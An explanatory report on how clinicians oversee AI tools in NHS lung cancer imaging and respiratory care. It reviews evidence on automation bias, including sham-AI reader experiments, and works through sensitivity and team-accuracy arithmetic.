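# Human oversight of AI recommendations in radiology and respiratory therapy: automation bias and the clinician's final decision

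## Which AI tools are used in lung and breathing care, and who decides?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) in lung and breathing care mainly to analyse chest images, interpret breathing tests or adjust ventilators, the machines that support or take over a patient's breathing. Most of the imaging software relies on deep learning. Developers train it on large collections of X-rays or CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) until it can pick out features such as a nodule, a small spot in the lung that is often harmless but can be an early cancer. The output may be a mark on an image, a measurement, a suggested diagnosis or, on some ventilators, a new setting. In nearly every use, a named clinician makes and signs the final decision about what happens to the patient.

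The value of that signature depends partly on automation bias, the human tendency to follow an automated recommendation and give too little weight to contrary evidence. It also depends on when the clinician sees the output, and on whether earlier decisions were automated without anyone signing off on them. Lung cancer is a useful example because AI can be used at several points in one patient's care, between the first X-ray and recovery from surgery. The path below follows England's National Health Service (NHS), which publishes its rules in detail.

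### One patient's path

A family doctor (GP) requests a chest X-ray for a cough that will not clear. The NHS timetable for suspected lung cancer gives the hospital 24 hours to report the X-ray, 72 hours from referral to do a CT scan and five days to see the patient in clinic, according to the Roy Castle Lung Cancer Foundation's *The National Optimal Lung Cancer Pathway aims to speed up diagnosis*. Treatment should start by day 49 under NHS England's *National Optimal Lung Cancer Pathway* (2020). Hospitals do not always meet these targets. A clinician at one London hospital trust told Hospital Healthcare Europe that the trust was missing the CT target badly. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, attributes slow X-ray reports partly to a backlog.

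X-ray software marks suspicious areas, displays a confidence level and can move an image up the queue. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten regional networks of English hospitals as they bought and installed such tools. Human readers there had to complete their own assessment before they looked at the AI's, and their interpretation took precedence. A radiologist or a reporting radiographer signs the report. In one network the reader also attaches a standard code, and a patient coded as high suspicion of cancer is due a CT scan within 72 hours, whatever the software has marked.

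On the CT scan, software can find nodules, measure their volume and compare them with earlier scans. Whether the hospital should use it depends on why the patient is having the scan. If symptoms prompted the scan, as here, NICE recommends the software for research only, because it could lead doctors to follow up many nodules that are unlikely to be cancer. In the NHS lung screening programme, which scans people aged 55 to 74 at raised risk, hospitals may use the same software alongside a clinician while they gather more evidence.

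The rules on who decides are most explicit in screening. Under NHS England's *Standard protocol prepared for the Lung Cancer Screening Programme* (2019), "the radiologist decides the final disposition of any nodule", and may dismiss one that the software has flagged. But the software's volume measurement largely determines what happens next. On a first scan, a solid nodule below 80 cubic millimetres needs no follow-up until the next routine scan two years later. A nodule between 80 and 300 cubic millimetres leads to a repeat scan after three months. At 300 or more, the radiologist refers the patient if the Brock score, a formula that estimates the chance of cancer, reaches 10%. For a patient with a score above 10%, a reading of 290 cubic millimetres means a three-month wait and a reading of 310 means referral, although the two nodules differ by about 0.2 millimetres in diameter.

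The radiologist must check by eye that the software has outlined the nodule properly, and can measure the diameter by hand if it has not. NHS England advises against adjusting the outline by hand because this may add an unknown amount of variation, so the clinician mostly either accepts the software's measurement or rejects it. On later scans, the software also calculates the volume doubling time. A nodule that doubles in under 400 days needs further investigation once it is big enough to treat or sample, and the patient can return to yearly scans if it takes more than 600 days.

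If the nodule looks dangerous, a doctor takes a tissue sample. NHS England's *NHS launches trailblazing AI and robot pilot to spot lung cancer sooner* (January 2026) describes a pilot at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. Software flags the nodules most likely to be cancerous, and a robotic camera guides instruments to nodules as small as 6 millimetres. Laboratory specialists and the cancer team then confirm or rule out cancer. Testing the tissue will show if the software ranked a harmless nodule too high, though only after the patient has had a procedure, but it can miss a cancer ranked too low because doctors may not have taken a sample.

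The results go to the lung cancer multidisciplinary team, in which radiologists, chest physicians, surgeons, cancer specialists and nurses meet to plan the treatment. AI has no formal role in the meeting, but the team receives its measurements with the images. NHS England wants the radiologist to have the software's outlines and doubling times, partly so that they reach the team efficiently. The team recommends a treatment, and the treating specialist and the patient make the final decision.

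Before lung surgery, breathing tests help the surgeon judge whether the patient can manage with less lung. The most common is spirometry, in which the patient blows hard into a device that records how much air comes out and how fast. According to NICE, software can grade how well the patient blew, classify the result as obstructive (narrowed airways) or restrictive (reduced lung volume) and suggest a diagnosis. In April 2026 NICE allowed NHS services to use one such product, ArtiQ.Spiro, for three years while its maker collects evidence, on condition that a healthcare professional makes the final diagnosis. The permission covers asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in general practice and community centres. It does not cover fitness for lung surgery, which the surgeon and anaesthetist still judge.

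The surgeon and patient decide together whether to operate and how much lung to remove, relying partly on the measurements from earlier steps. A ventilator breathes for the patient during the operation and sometimes for a while afterwards in intensive care. Some ventilators offer closed-loop ventilation, in which the machine monitors the patient and changes its own settings within limits a clinician has chosen, without the clinician approving each change.

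### Radiologists, reporting radiographers and respiratory therapists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, sign the reports and advise the multidisciplinary team. To read scans for the English screening programme, a radiologist must report at least 500 chest CTs a year, attend a chest team meeting, complete approved training and take part in regular performance review. NHS England asks radiologists to read 12 to 20 scans per session, normally four hours, and expects them to reach 20 or more as they get used to automated reporting. At 20 scans in four hours, a radiologist has 12 minutes to read each scan and check the software. EMJ's *NHS Lung Cancer Screening Scales Imaging Nationwide* describes a single national network of 180 consultant chest radiologists who read these scans, with a named consultant accountable for each report.

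Radiographers take the images. In the UK, some complete postgraduate training to become reporting radiographers, who write and sign reports on the types of image their hospital has agreed, often including chest X-rays. Radiologists still report screening CT, though researchers have tested whether radiographers could do it. In *The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes* (2022), radiographers found fewer of the clinically significant nodules than radiologists did, even with detection software. They raised few false alarms and did well at detecting the cancers that doctors later confirmed.

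Respiratory therapists, most common in North America and the Gulf states, run ventilators, oxygen therapy and breathing tests. *Unveiling the Influence of AI on Advancements in Respiratory Care* (Alqahtani, Alanazi and colleagues, 2024) lists breathing tests among the profession's crucial responsibilities. The skill lies largely in coaching the patient, because a half-hearted blow gives a misleading result. Therapists also look at chest X-rays in critical care. Usually, they adjust a ventilator under a doctor's order or an agreed protocol, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. Elsewhere, including in the UK, nurses, physiotherapists and physiologists share this work.

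Other staff may see the AI's output too. Ramsay and colleagues found that some English networks showed it to radiologists only, some to radiologists and radiographers, and some to all clinical staff. One hospital decided to log who had been trained on the tool, and recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the image system and staff change more often. An emergency doctor may treat a patient before any radiologist has reported the X-ray, so the AI's reading could be the only one available.

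### How much authority the software has

The same algorithm can have very different levels of authority depending on where a hospital uses it in the clinical workflow. The table is ordered from least authority to most.

| Degree of authority | What the software does | Lung or breathing example | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the worklist | Sorts scans by urgency | "Critical", "high" and "standard" labels on chest X-rays | Reads every scan, in the software's order |
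| Second reader | Shows its findings after the clinician's own reading | Chest X-ray tools in English hospitals | Keeps or revises the first judgement |
| Concurrent aid | Shows its marks from the start | Nodule detection on screening CT | Accepts or dismisses each mark |
| Draft report | Fills in findings or text | Automated structured reports in lung screening | Corrects and signs |
| Clearing normal scans | Issues a normal report with no human reading | ChestLink, for chest X-rays | Reads the remaining scans |
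| Changing treatment | Alters the therapy directly | INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode | Sets limits, watches and overrides |

When software orders the worklist, a radiologist still reads every image, but nobody signs off on the order. A cancer that the software places in the "standard" group waits longer, and no report records the delay. The Scottish NHS is planning national use of this kind of tool. Its Right Decisions page *Lung cancer* describes pilots in which software picks out high-risk X-rays for rapid reporting, with CT to follow within another 72 hours.

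The labels also weaken the second-reader arrangement. Readers in the English programme are supposed to record a judgement before they see the AI's findings, a workflow known as an independent first read. But a radiologist who opens an X-ray from the "critical" group already has a fair idea of what the software found. Ramsay and colleagues also mention a stipulation in the programme that the tools should not influence clinical decisions. Taken literally, this would defeat the purpose of a second reader, which can only catch a missed cancer by changing a clinician's decision.

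For screening CT, NHS England permits AI as either a second reader or a concurrent reader and prefers neither. Radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand add a "first-reader" mode in their joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They warn that the choice of mode may affect how a study measures the benefit of AI. Accuracy figures from one mode therefore do not apply to another.

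AI software can help draft the report on a scan. NHS England lists automated structured reporting, in which software fills in the fields of a standard form, as a desirable feature of screening software. Reports that AI populates more fully were still being researched in February 2026, according to the engineer René Vidal in an interview with CNN (Eadicicco, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). In both cases, the clinician starts from the software's account of the scan and has to notice what is wrong or missing.

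The last two degrees remove the human from individual decisions. The company Oxipit designed ChestLink to report chest X-rays on its own when it is highly confident that they are normal. In England it may not work that way at present, because NICE lists it among 13 X-ray products that need more research and lets hospitals that already use such software continue only alongside clinician review. INTELLiVENT-ASV already acts alone from minute to minute, adjusting the size and rate of breaths, the pressure and the oxygen based on the patient's carbon dioxide and oxygen levels. Alqahtani and colleagues point out that most closed-loop modes use feedback control and are not, strictly speaking, AI, but the table includes them because they change treatment without a clinician deciding each adjustment.

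### Sensitivity, specificity and 1,000 X-rays

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a reader or a tool is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader or tool identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A false positive is a positive result for someone who does not have the disease, and a false negative is a missed case.

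Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 30 of them have lung cancer. That is the rate found in an audit at the London trust mentioned above, three cancers for every 100 GP referrals. The audit counted referrals, so the rate among ordinary chest X-rays is probably lower. Suppose also that the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, figures chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

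| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the X-ray | 24 (true positives) | 97 (false positives) | 121 |
| Tool does not flag it | 6 (false negatives) | 873 (true negatives) | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only about one in five flagged X-rays belongs to someone with cancer, even though the tool correctly clears about 90% of healthy people. If 10 of the 1,000 people had cancer instead of 30, the figure would fall to about one in 13. A radiologist using this tool must overrule most of its flags and also find the six of the 30 cancers that it missed.

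The problem is worse because undiagnosed lung cancer is rare. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) describes a multinational study, reported in December, that found 209 undiagnosed lung malignancies through AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays, or roughly one in 2,400. At the table's specificity, a tool would flag about 50,000 people without cancer in a group that size. A hospital can avoid this by setting a stricter threshold, but the tool will then miss more cancers.

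CT tools need a different count of false marks, because one scan can have several. NHS England requires fewer than two false marks per scan on average. Under that limit, a radiologist who reads 20 scans in a session could still have to dismiss more than 30 false marks.

None of these figures measures how accurate clinicians are when they use the tool, which is what matters to the patient. In 2023, NICE looked for studies comparing software-assisted and unassisted reading of GP-requested chest X-rays and found none.

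### How widely hospitals use these tools

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise medical AI before companies can sell it. Radiologist Pouyan Golshani and colleagues counted 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, of which 1,094 (76.5%) were for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA's list, as updated on 4 September 2026, has 1,614 entries by the tally in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Of the 181 devices with decisions dated in 2026, 135 are for radiology, which brings the radiology total to a little above 1,200.

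These are counts of products that companies are allowed to sell, and they are a poor guide to how many hospitals use them or whether patients benefit. Nearly all the devices reached the market because they were similar enough to an existing one. IntuitionLabs also cites a review of 691 devices on an earlier version of the list, in which data from a randomised trial were reported for only 1.6%.

England has better data on actual use. In 2023 NHS England began a £21 million programme to introduce AI tools for chest imaging in 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts. Ramsay and colleagues found that the rollout was slower and harder than planned. The tools were due to go live from December 2023, but only 24 trusts were using them by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. On 10 June 2026 ministers announced the next stage in the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions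 of NHS patients*. Chest X-ray AI was then available in about half of England's trusts, and a further £20 million would extend it to all of them by 2029. The NHS performs more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. Ministers described the tools as a "second pair of eyes", with clinicians "firmly in control".

*AI rollout in NHS to increase*, Quinn's report for the broadcaster LBC, gives the government's main evidence, which is data from 25 trusts showing that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days previously "for the most complex cases". If the four-day average covers all scans and the eight-day figure only the complex ones, the comparison overstates the time saved. Neither figure measures accuracy. The government called the technology proven, although NICE had concluded in its 2023 guidance that the NHS should not use it for clinical decisions until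 more evidence was available. Delays in the first programme prevented Ramsay and colleagues from studying its effect on patients. They found that the ten networks had chosen products from just two of the sixteen suppliers that bid, so a weakness in either product would affect many hospitals at once.

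## What is automation bias, and why does it arise?

Automation bias occurs only when a clinician relies on automated output instead of contrary evidence that they had or could easily have found. A radiologist who agrees with accurate software is not showing this bias, nor is one who changes her mind because the software marked a nodule she had overlooked.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The aviation industry increasingly automated the cockpit in the late twentieth century, largely because investigators traced many accidents to human error. In the 1990s two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began to study whether the new equipment caused errors of its own. Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing"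 (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated hiring advice). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this definition, a biased pilot uses the computer's advice as a substitute for checking the instruments, rather than weighing the two and choosing badly.

One of the clearest early measurements of automation bias comes from Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator, where they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at each waypoint on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced when something needed a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

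Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for the unaided group, because the aid was usually right.

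In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used three terms for problems with automation. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which includes automation bias. "Disuse," or under-reliance, is neglecting automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people left to supervise it, who end up with whatever duties the machine cannot perform.

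Medicine already had automated advice by then, from software that interpreted heart tracings or checked prescriptions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

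Kate Goddard and colleagues systematically reviewed clinical studies of automation bias in 2012. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in those studies abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a 2017 analysis by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely.

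There is good evidence that automation bias exists, but no single figure for how often it happens. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that many experiments report automation bias while others report little or none, and that those that find it differ on its size and cause. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on physicians who use AI for diagnosis and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or weak designs, which cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is.

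### Omission and commission errors with a lung nodule

Mosier and Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error happens when a person misses something because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose a radiologist reads a screening CT with the software's marks visible from the start. The software marked two harmless nodules and missed a third, 7 millimetres across, that lies against a blood vessel. The radiologist checks both marks, searches the rest of the lung less carefully than usual and signs the report without mentioning the third nodule. If she would have found it without the software, this is an omission error.

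A commission error happens when a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Suppose the software includes part of a neighbouring vessel in its outline of a nodule and reports a volume of 320 cubic millimetres when the true volume is 200. The radiologist accepts the figure even though the mistake is visible on the image, and a patient with a high Brock score goes for urgent investigation when the protocol called for a repeat scan in three months.

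A commission error can also lead to a missed diagnosis. If the outline had left out part of the nodule and produced a volume of 70 cubic millimetres, a radiologist who accepted it would have followed wrong advice, sent the patient away for two years and possibly missed a cancer. The distinction between omission and commission is also unclear when software labels a whole X-ray "normal", since a reader who misses a tumour there has both lacked a warning and accepted a wrong statement. Studies differ in how they count such cases.

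### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several overlapping causes of automation bias. The strongest evidence is that people look less carefully when a machine also analyses the case, disagree less when disagreeing takes work, and shift their own answers towards a suggested one. The evidence on trust and time pressure is mixed, and the argument that rare disease contributes rests mostly on arithmetic.

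The oldest explanation is that people rely on automation to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Skitka's flight experiment supports at least the behavioural part of this explanation, because students with the aid missed far more events than students who faced the same events without it. The aided students' motive is less clear. They rated the session as just as effortful as the unaided students did, and they followed the moving target no better, so any effort they saved did not go into that task. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both types.

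In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried adding another crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling students during training that they must verify everything. None of these reduced omission or commission errors. Explaining both types of error to the students in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unflagged events as before.

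A related cause is the effort of checking a particular output, as distinct from a general wish to do less. Skitka tested whether people who follow wrong advice have seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or have never looked. She gave participants written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear reactor, which set out the computer's recommendation, the gauge readings and the reliability of each side by side. Presented this way, the preference for automated information disappeared, and participants' choices were influenced by reliability and the risks of acting or doing nothing. She concluded that people mostly go wrong by failing to check.

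A radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot, but checking the absence of marks takes much more work because she has to search the whole lung, which is the job the software was supposed to make easier. If Skitka is right, omission errors should be harder to prevent than commission errors, and Skitka's training results fit that.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of making disagreement take more effort, using a much larger group. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each figure appeared with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to say that a figure was wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one.

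Having to type corrections made participants reject fewer of the AI's suggestions, so more of the wrong ones got through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as an example of automation bias. But these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. After adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics, Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. In lung screening, accepting a wrong suggestion and rejecting a correct one do not have the same consequences, so a reader whose accuracy stayed the same could still miss more cancers.

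Another proposed cause is trust that builds as a system gives correct outputs. According to the review *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors from a system that has been generally reliable, a lapse it calls automation complacency. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a similar pattern among readers of chest X-rays, who performed better with a more accurate AI and were also more willing to accept its suggestions. Much of this trust is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when the system gives a wrong answer on an unusual image with its usual confidence, and clinicians accept it because the system has been right about ordinary images.

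A short run of good results does not seem to be enough to make people rely more on a system. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. People can also follow a system too readily without overestimating it. Skitka's students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when they were right 94% of the time, and most still followed wrong instructions. Existing attitudes mattered more in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where people who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more of its errors. This is a correlation, and fewer than half the participants had taken the survey, but it suggests that some people trust a system before they see any of its outputs.

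Anchoring occurs when a person's judgement shifts towards a figure or answer they saw first. Rosbach and colleagues measured it in 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate before genetic tests on many cancers because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The images showed breast and bowel cancer, so the evidence comes from pathology, not lung imaging. Each expert estimated 20 images alone, then the same 20 two weeks later with a working AI's predictions on screen. The predictions were very accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for many of the rest.

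The usual measure of anchoring on advice is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway towards the AI's prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that is limited to the range 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.51, whereas people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice from others. In a separate statistical model, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44.

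A weight near one half is sensible if the expert and the AI are equally good and have worked independently. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's prediction on images where it was further from the truth than their own first estimate. They moved less on those images, so they seem to have recognised some of the poor predictions, but they did not manage to ignore them. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which protects against bad advice but also means giving up some good advice.

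Findings are mixed on whether workload and time pressure make automation bias worse. They would be expected to, because a hurried reader has less attention for checking. Rosbach and colleagues put half the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. The average weight of advice was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. The experts abandoned 19 correct judgements for wrong advice in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. Other experiments on automation have found less reliance under time pressure, and Ziadeh and Knoche note that overloaded people sometimes stop using a system altogether. A countdown is also a poor substitute for the pressure radiologists face at work, which comes from the number of scans still waiting.

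How rare a disease is affects what readers learn from using a tool. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, only six of the 879 patients with unflagged X-rays had cancer, so a reader who trusted every unflagged X-ray would be right more than 99% of the time. She might not hear about the six missed cancers for months, if at all. But four out of five flags were false. She therefore learns to relax when the tool flags nothing, which encourages omission errors, and to doubt its flags, which encourages under-reliance.

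*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* supports the first half of this argument, reporting that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Parasuraman and Riley made the second half in 1997, when they wrote that people commonly stop using automation because of false alarms, which often arise because designers have not considered how rare the condition is. There is little direct experimental support. Beck and colleagues planted errors in four of the seven suggestions they scored, and Rosbach and colleagues' AI was also often wrong. Frequent errors are easier to study, but we can learn little from them about a reader who meets one missed cancer in several hundred normal scans.

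### How researchers measure the bias

A high rate of agreement between clinicians and AI is not evidence of bias. Suppose a radiologist and a tool each classify 90% of X-rays correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of the X-rays and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% without either influencing the other. If they tend to make mistakes on the same images, they will agree more often. A hospital that finds 95% agreement between its radiologists and its software cannot tell from that number whether the radiologists are checking carefully or approving everything.

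A wrong decision after wrong advice does not prove automation bias, because the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of the planted errors that changed digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. Some of those who missed the harder errors were probably deferring to the AI. Others may not have known the rule and would have been wrong without any suggestion. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot separate deference from not knowing the rule.

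Goddard and colleagues recommended the most direct method of measuring automation bias, which is to record the clinician's judgement before and after the advice appears. Researchers then count what Goddard and colleagues called negative consultations, in which the clinician reverses a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Interpretation |
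|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias (negative consultation) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

Rosbach and colleagues applied this method to their 560 AI-assisted estimates. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. The experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct answer in the other 38. Even so, their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it.

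Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 reversals as a share of all 560 estimates. A clinician can make this error only when her first judgement is right and the advice is wrong, so the rate among estimates where it was possible must be higher. If a tool is seldom wrong, the percentage of all decisions will be low even if clinicians follow every one of its mistakes. Comparisons between studies, including the 6% to 11% range from Goddard's review, therefore depend on how often the advice in each study was wrong.

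The figure may also include reversals that the AI did not cause. The experts made their two estimates two weeks apart, and people vary when they repeat a difficult visual judgement. An expert could estimate 24% the first time and 27% the second, and so cross the threshold, without any influence from the AI. The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how many reversals to expect from ordinary variation.

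Counting reversals also misses automation bias in concurrent reading, because the clinician sees the output from the start and never forms an independent first judgement to reverse. To detect omission errors there, researchers have to compare people with and without the aid on the same cases, as Skitka did.

### When a reader with AI does worse than a reader alone

Whether automation bias leaves patients worse off overall depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how readers respond. For cancer detection, a short formula connects the two:

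Team sensitivity = s·h₁ + (1 − s)·h₂

Here s is the AI's sensitivity, h₁ is the share of AI-flagged cancers that the reader reports, and h₂ is the share of AI-missed cancers that the reader finds. The first term covers the cancers the AI flags, and the second covers those it misses.

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose a radiologist finds 75% of cancers when working alone. With AI, she reports 92% of the cancers the AI flags, because the marks draw her attention to some she would have overlooked. She finds only 45% of those it misses, because she searches unmarked areas less thoroughly. The table shows the results for 100 cancers with a good tool and a weaker one.

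| | AI sensitivity 0.9 | AI sensitivity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flags | 90 | 60 |
| Of these, the reader reports | 82.8 | 55.2 |
| Cancers the AI misses | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, the reader finds | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| Team total | 87.3 | 73.2 |
| Reader alone | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The team's sensitivity is 0.873 with the good tool and 0.732 with the weaker one. The second figure is slightly below what the radiologist achieves alone, although she behaves the same way in both columns. If the AI's sensitivity were below about 0.64, she would find more cancers without it.

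The good tool also leads her to miss some cancers she would have found alone. Of the 10 cancers that the AI missed, she would have found 7.5 working alone, but she finds 4.5 with the tool. Three patients in every hundred with cancer therefore lose a diagnosis they would have had, while a larger number gain one. A trial that reported only overall sensitivity would look like a success even if this loss were much greater. If she found none of the cancers the AI missed, the team's sensitivity would still be 0.828, comfortably above her unaided 0.75.

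The example assumes that she would find 75% of both groups of cancers unaided. But a tumour that the AI misses may be faint or hidden behind a rib, and so harder for people to find too. If her unaided rate for those cancers were 55%, the drop to 45% would mean one additional missed cancer in the second group instead of three. If the AI tended to miss cancers that people find easily, the loss would be larger. The formula also ignores false alarms and keeps h₂ constant as the tool improves, although readers may search less carefully when they have learned to trust it. To measure a reader's actual loss, researchers need to compare h₂ on cancers the AI missed with the unaided detection rate for those same cancers. This is why some radiology experiments give readers deliberately wrong advice.

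## What happens to radiologists when the AI is wrong?

When AI fails to flag a cancer, radiologists are more likely to miss it than if they had read the same image without AI. Researchers have found this on chest X-rays and mammograms (breast X-rays), using both made-up AI advice and the mistakes of a commercial product. The evidence on false alarms is less consistent. Experiments that plant or select wrong answers are poorly suited to measuring how often wrong advice misleads radiologists in everyday work.

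The first evidence came from computer-aided detection (CAD), software older than deep learning that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues compared readers who saw the marks with readers who did not. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), which describes a similar experiment on lung cancer, reports Alberdi's results for cancers that the software had failed to mark. Readers with CAD recognised cancer 21% of the time, and readers without it 46%. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap could reflect a difference in skill. Several later experiments avoided this problem by having the same people read with and without AI.

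### Chest X-rays and a sham AI

Bernstein and colleagues asked six radiologists at one American site to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times between September 2020 and January 2022, with at least a month between sessions. Half the X-rays came from patients with a single biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and half from patients whose CT scan had shown no nodule. For each X-ray, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT.

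The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were testing different AI programs, but the experimenters had written the advice themselves, a method known as sham AI. One researcher had labeled each of the 90 images "Normal" or "Abnormal" and deliberately mislabeled 12, marking four X-rays showing cancer as "Normal" and eight clear ones as "Abnormal". The label appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter also read it aloud over a video call.

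The labels stayed the same in all three AI sessions, but the instructions changed. In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not be saved. In the third, they were told again that the results would be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal". The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists from the analysis for guessing that they were interested in his or her behaviour.

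The table shows the error rates on the 12 mislabelled X-rays, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Result kept, no box | Result deleted, no box | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled normal: share missed | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) |
| Clear X-rays labelled abnormal: share sent for CT | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

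The intervals are wide because the sample is small. Five radiologists each reading four cancers make only 20 readings per session, so the first row amounts to about one miss without AI and between four and seven with it. Still, the increase in misses with AI is hard to attribute to other causes. The same radiologists read the same images, and by the later sessions they had seen every image before, which should have made misses rarer.

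The second row is less clear. Even without AI, the radiologists wanted a CT for about half of these eight healthy patients, so the X-rays must have looked ambiguous, and an unnecessary CT has no consequences in an experiment. The wrong label made radiologists who were already unsure more likely to order the scan. The paper's abstract describes all the increases in error as statistically significant, but the rise in false alarms in the session with the box narrowly missed the usual threshold.

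On the 78 X-rays with correct labels, the radiologists were more accurate with the sham AI than without it.

### Deleting the AI's result or drawing a box

Bernstein and colleagues concluded that hospitals could limit the harm from incorrect AI results either by deleting the AI's result or by having the software draw a box around the suspicious area. They compared each change with the session in which the result was kept without a box.

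| Change | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the result | 33.0% to 26.7% (p = 0.13) | 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03) |
| Drawing a box | 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04) | 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.19) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. By that standard, deleting the result reduced only false alarms, and the box reduced only missed cancers. With four comparisons, at least one is more likely to look significant by chance, and none of the four meets the p-value of about 0.0125 or less that a standard correction would require. Each of the two significant differences amounts to two or three readings.

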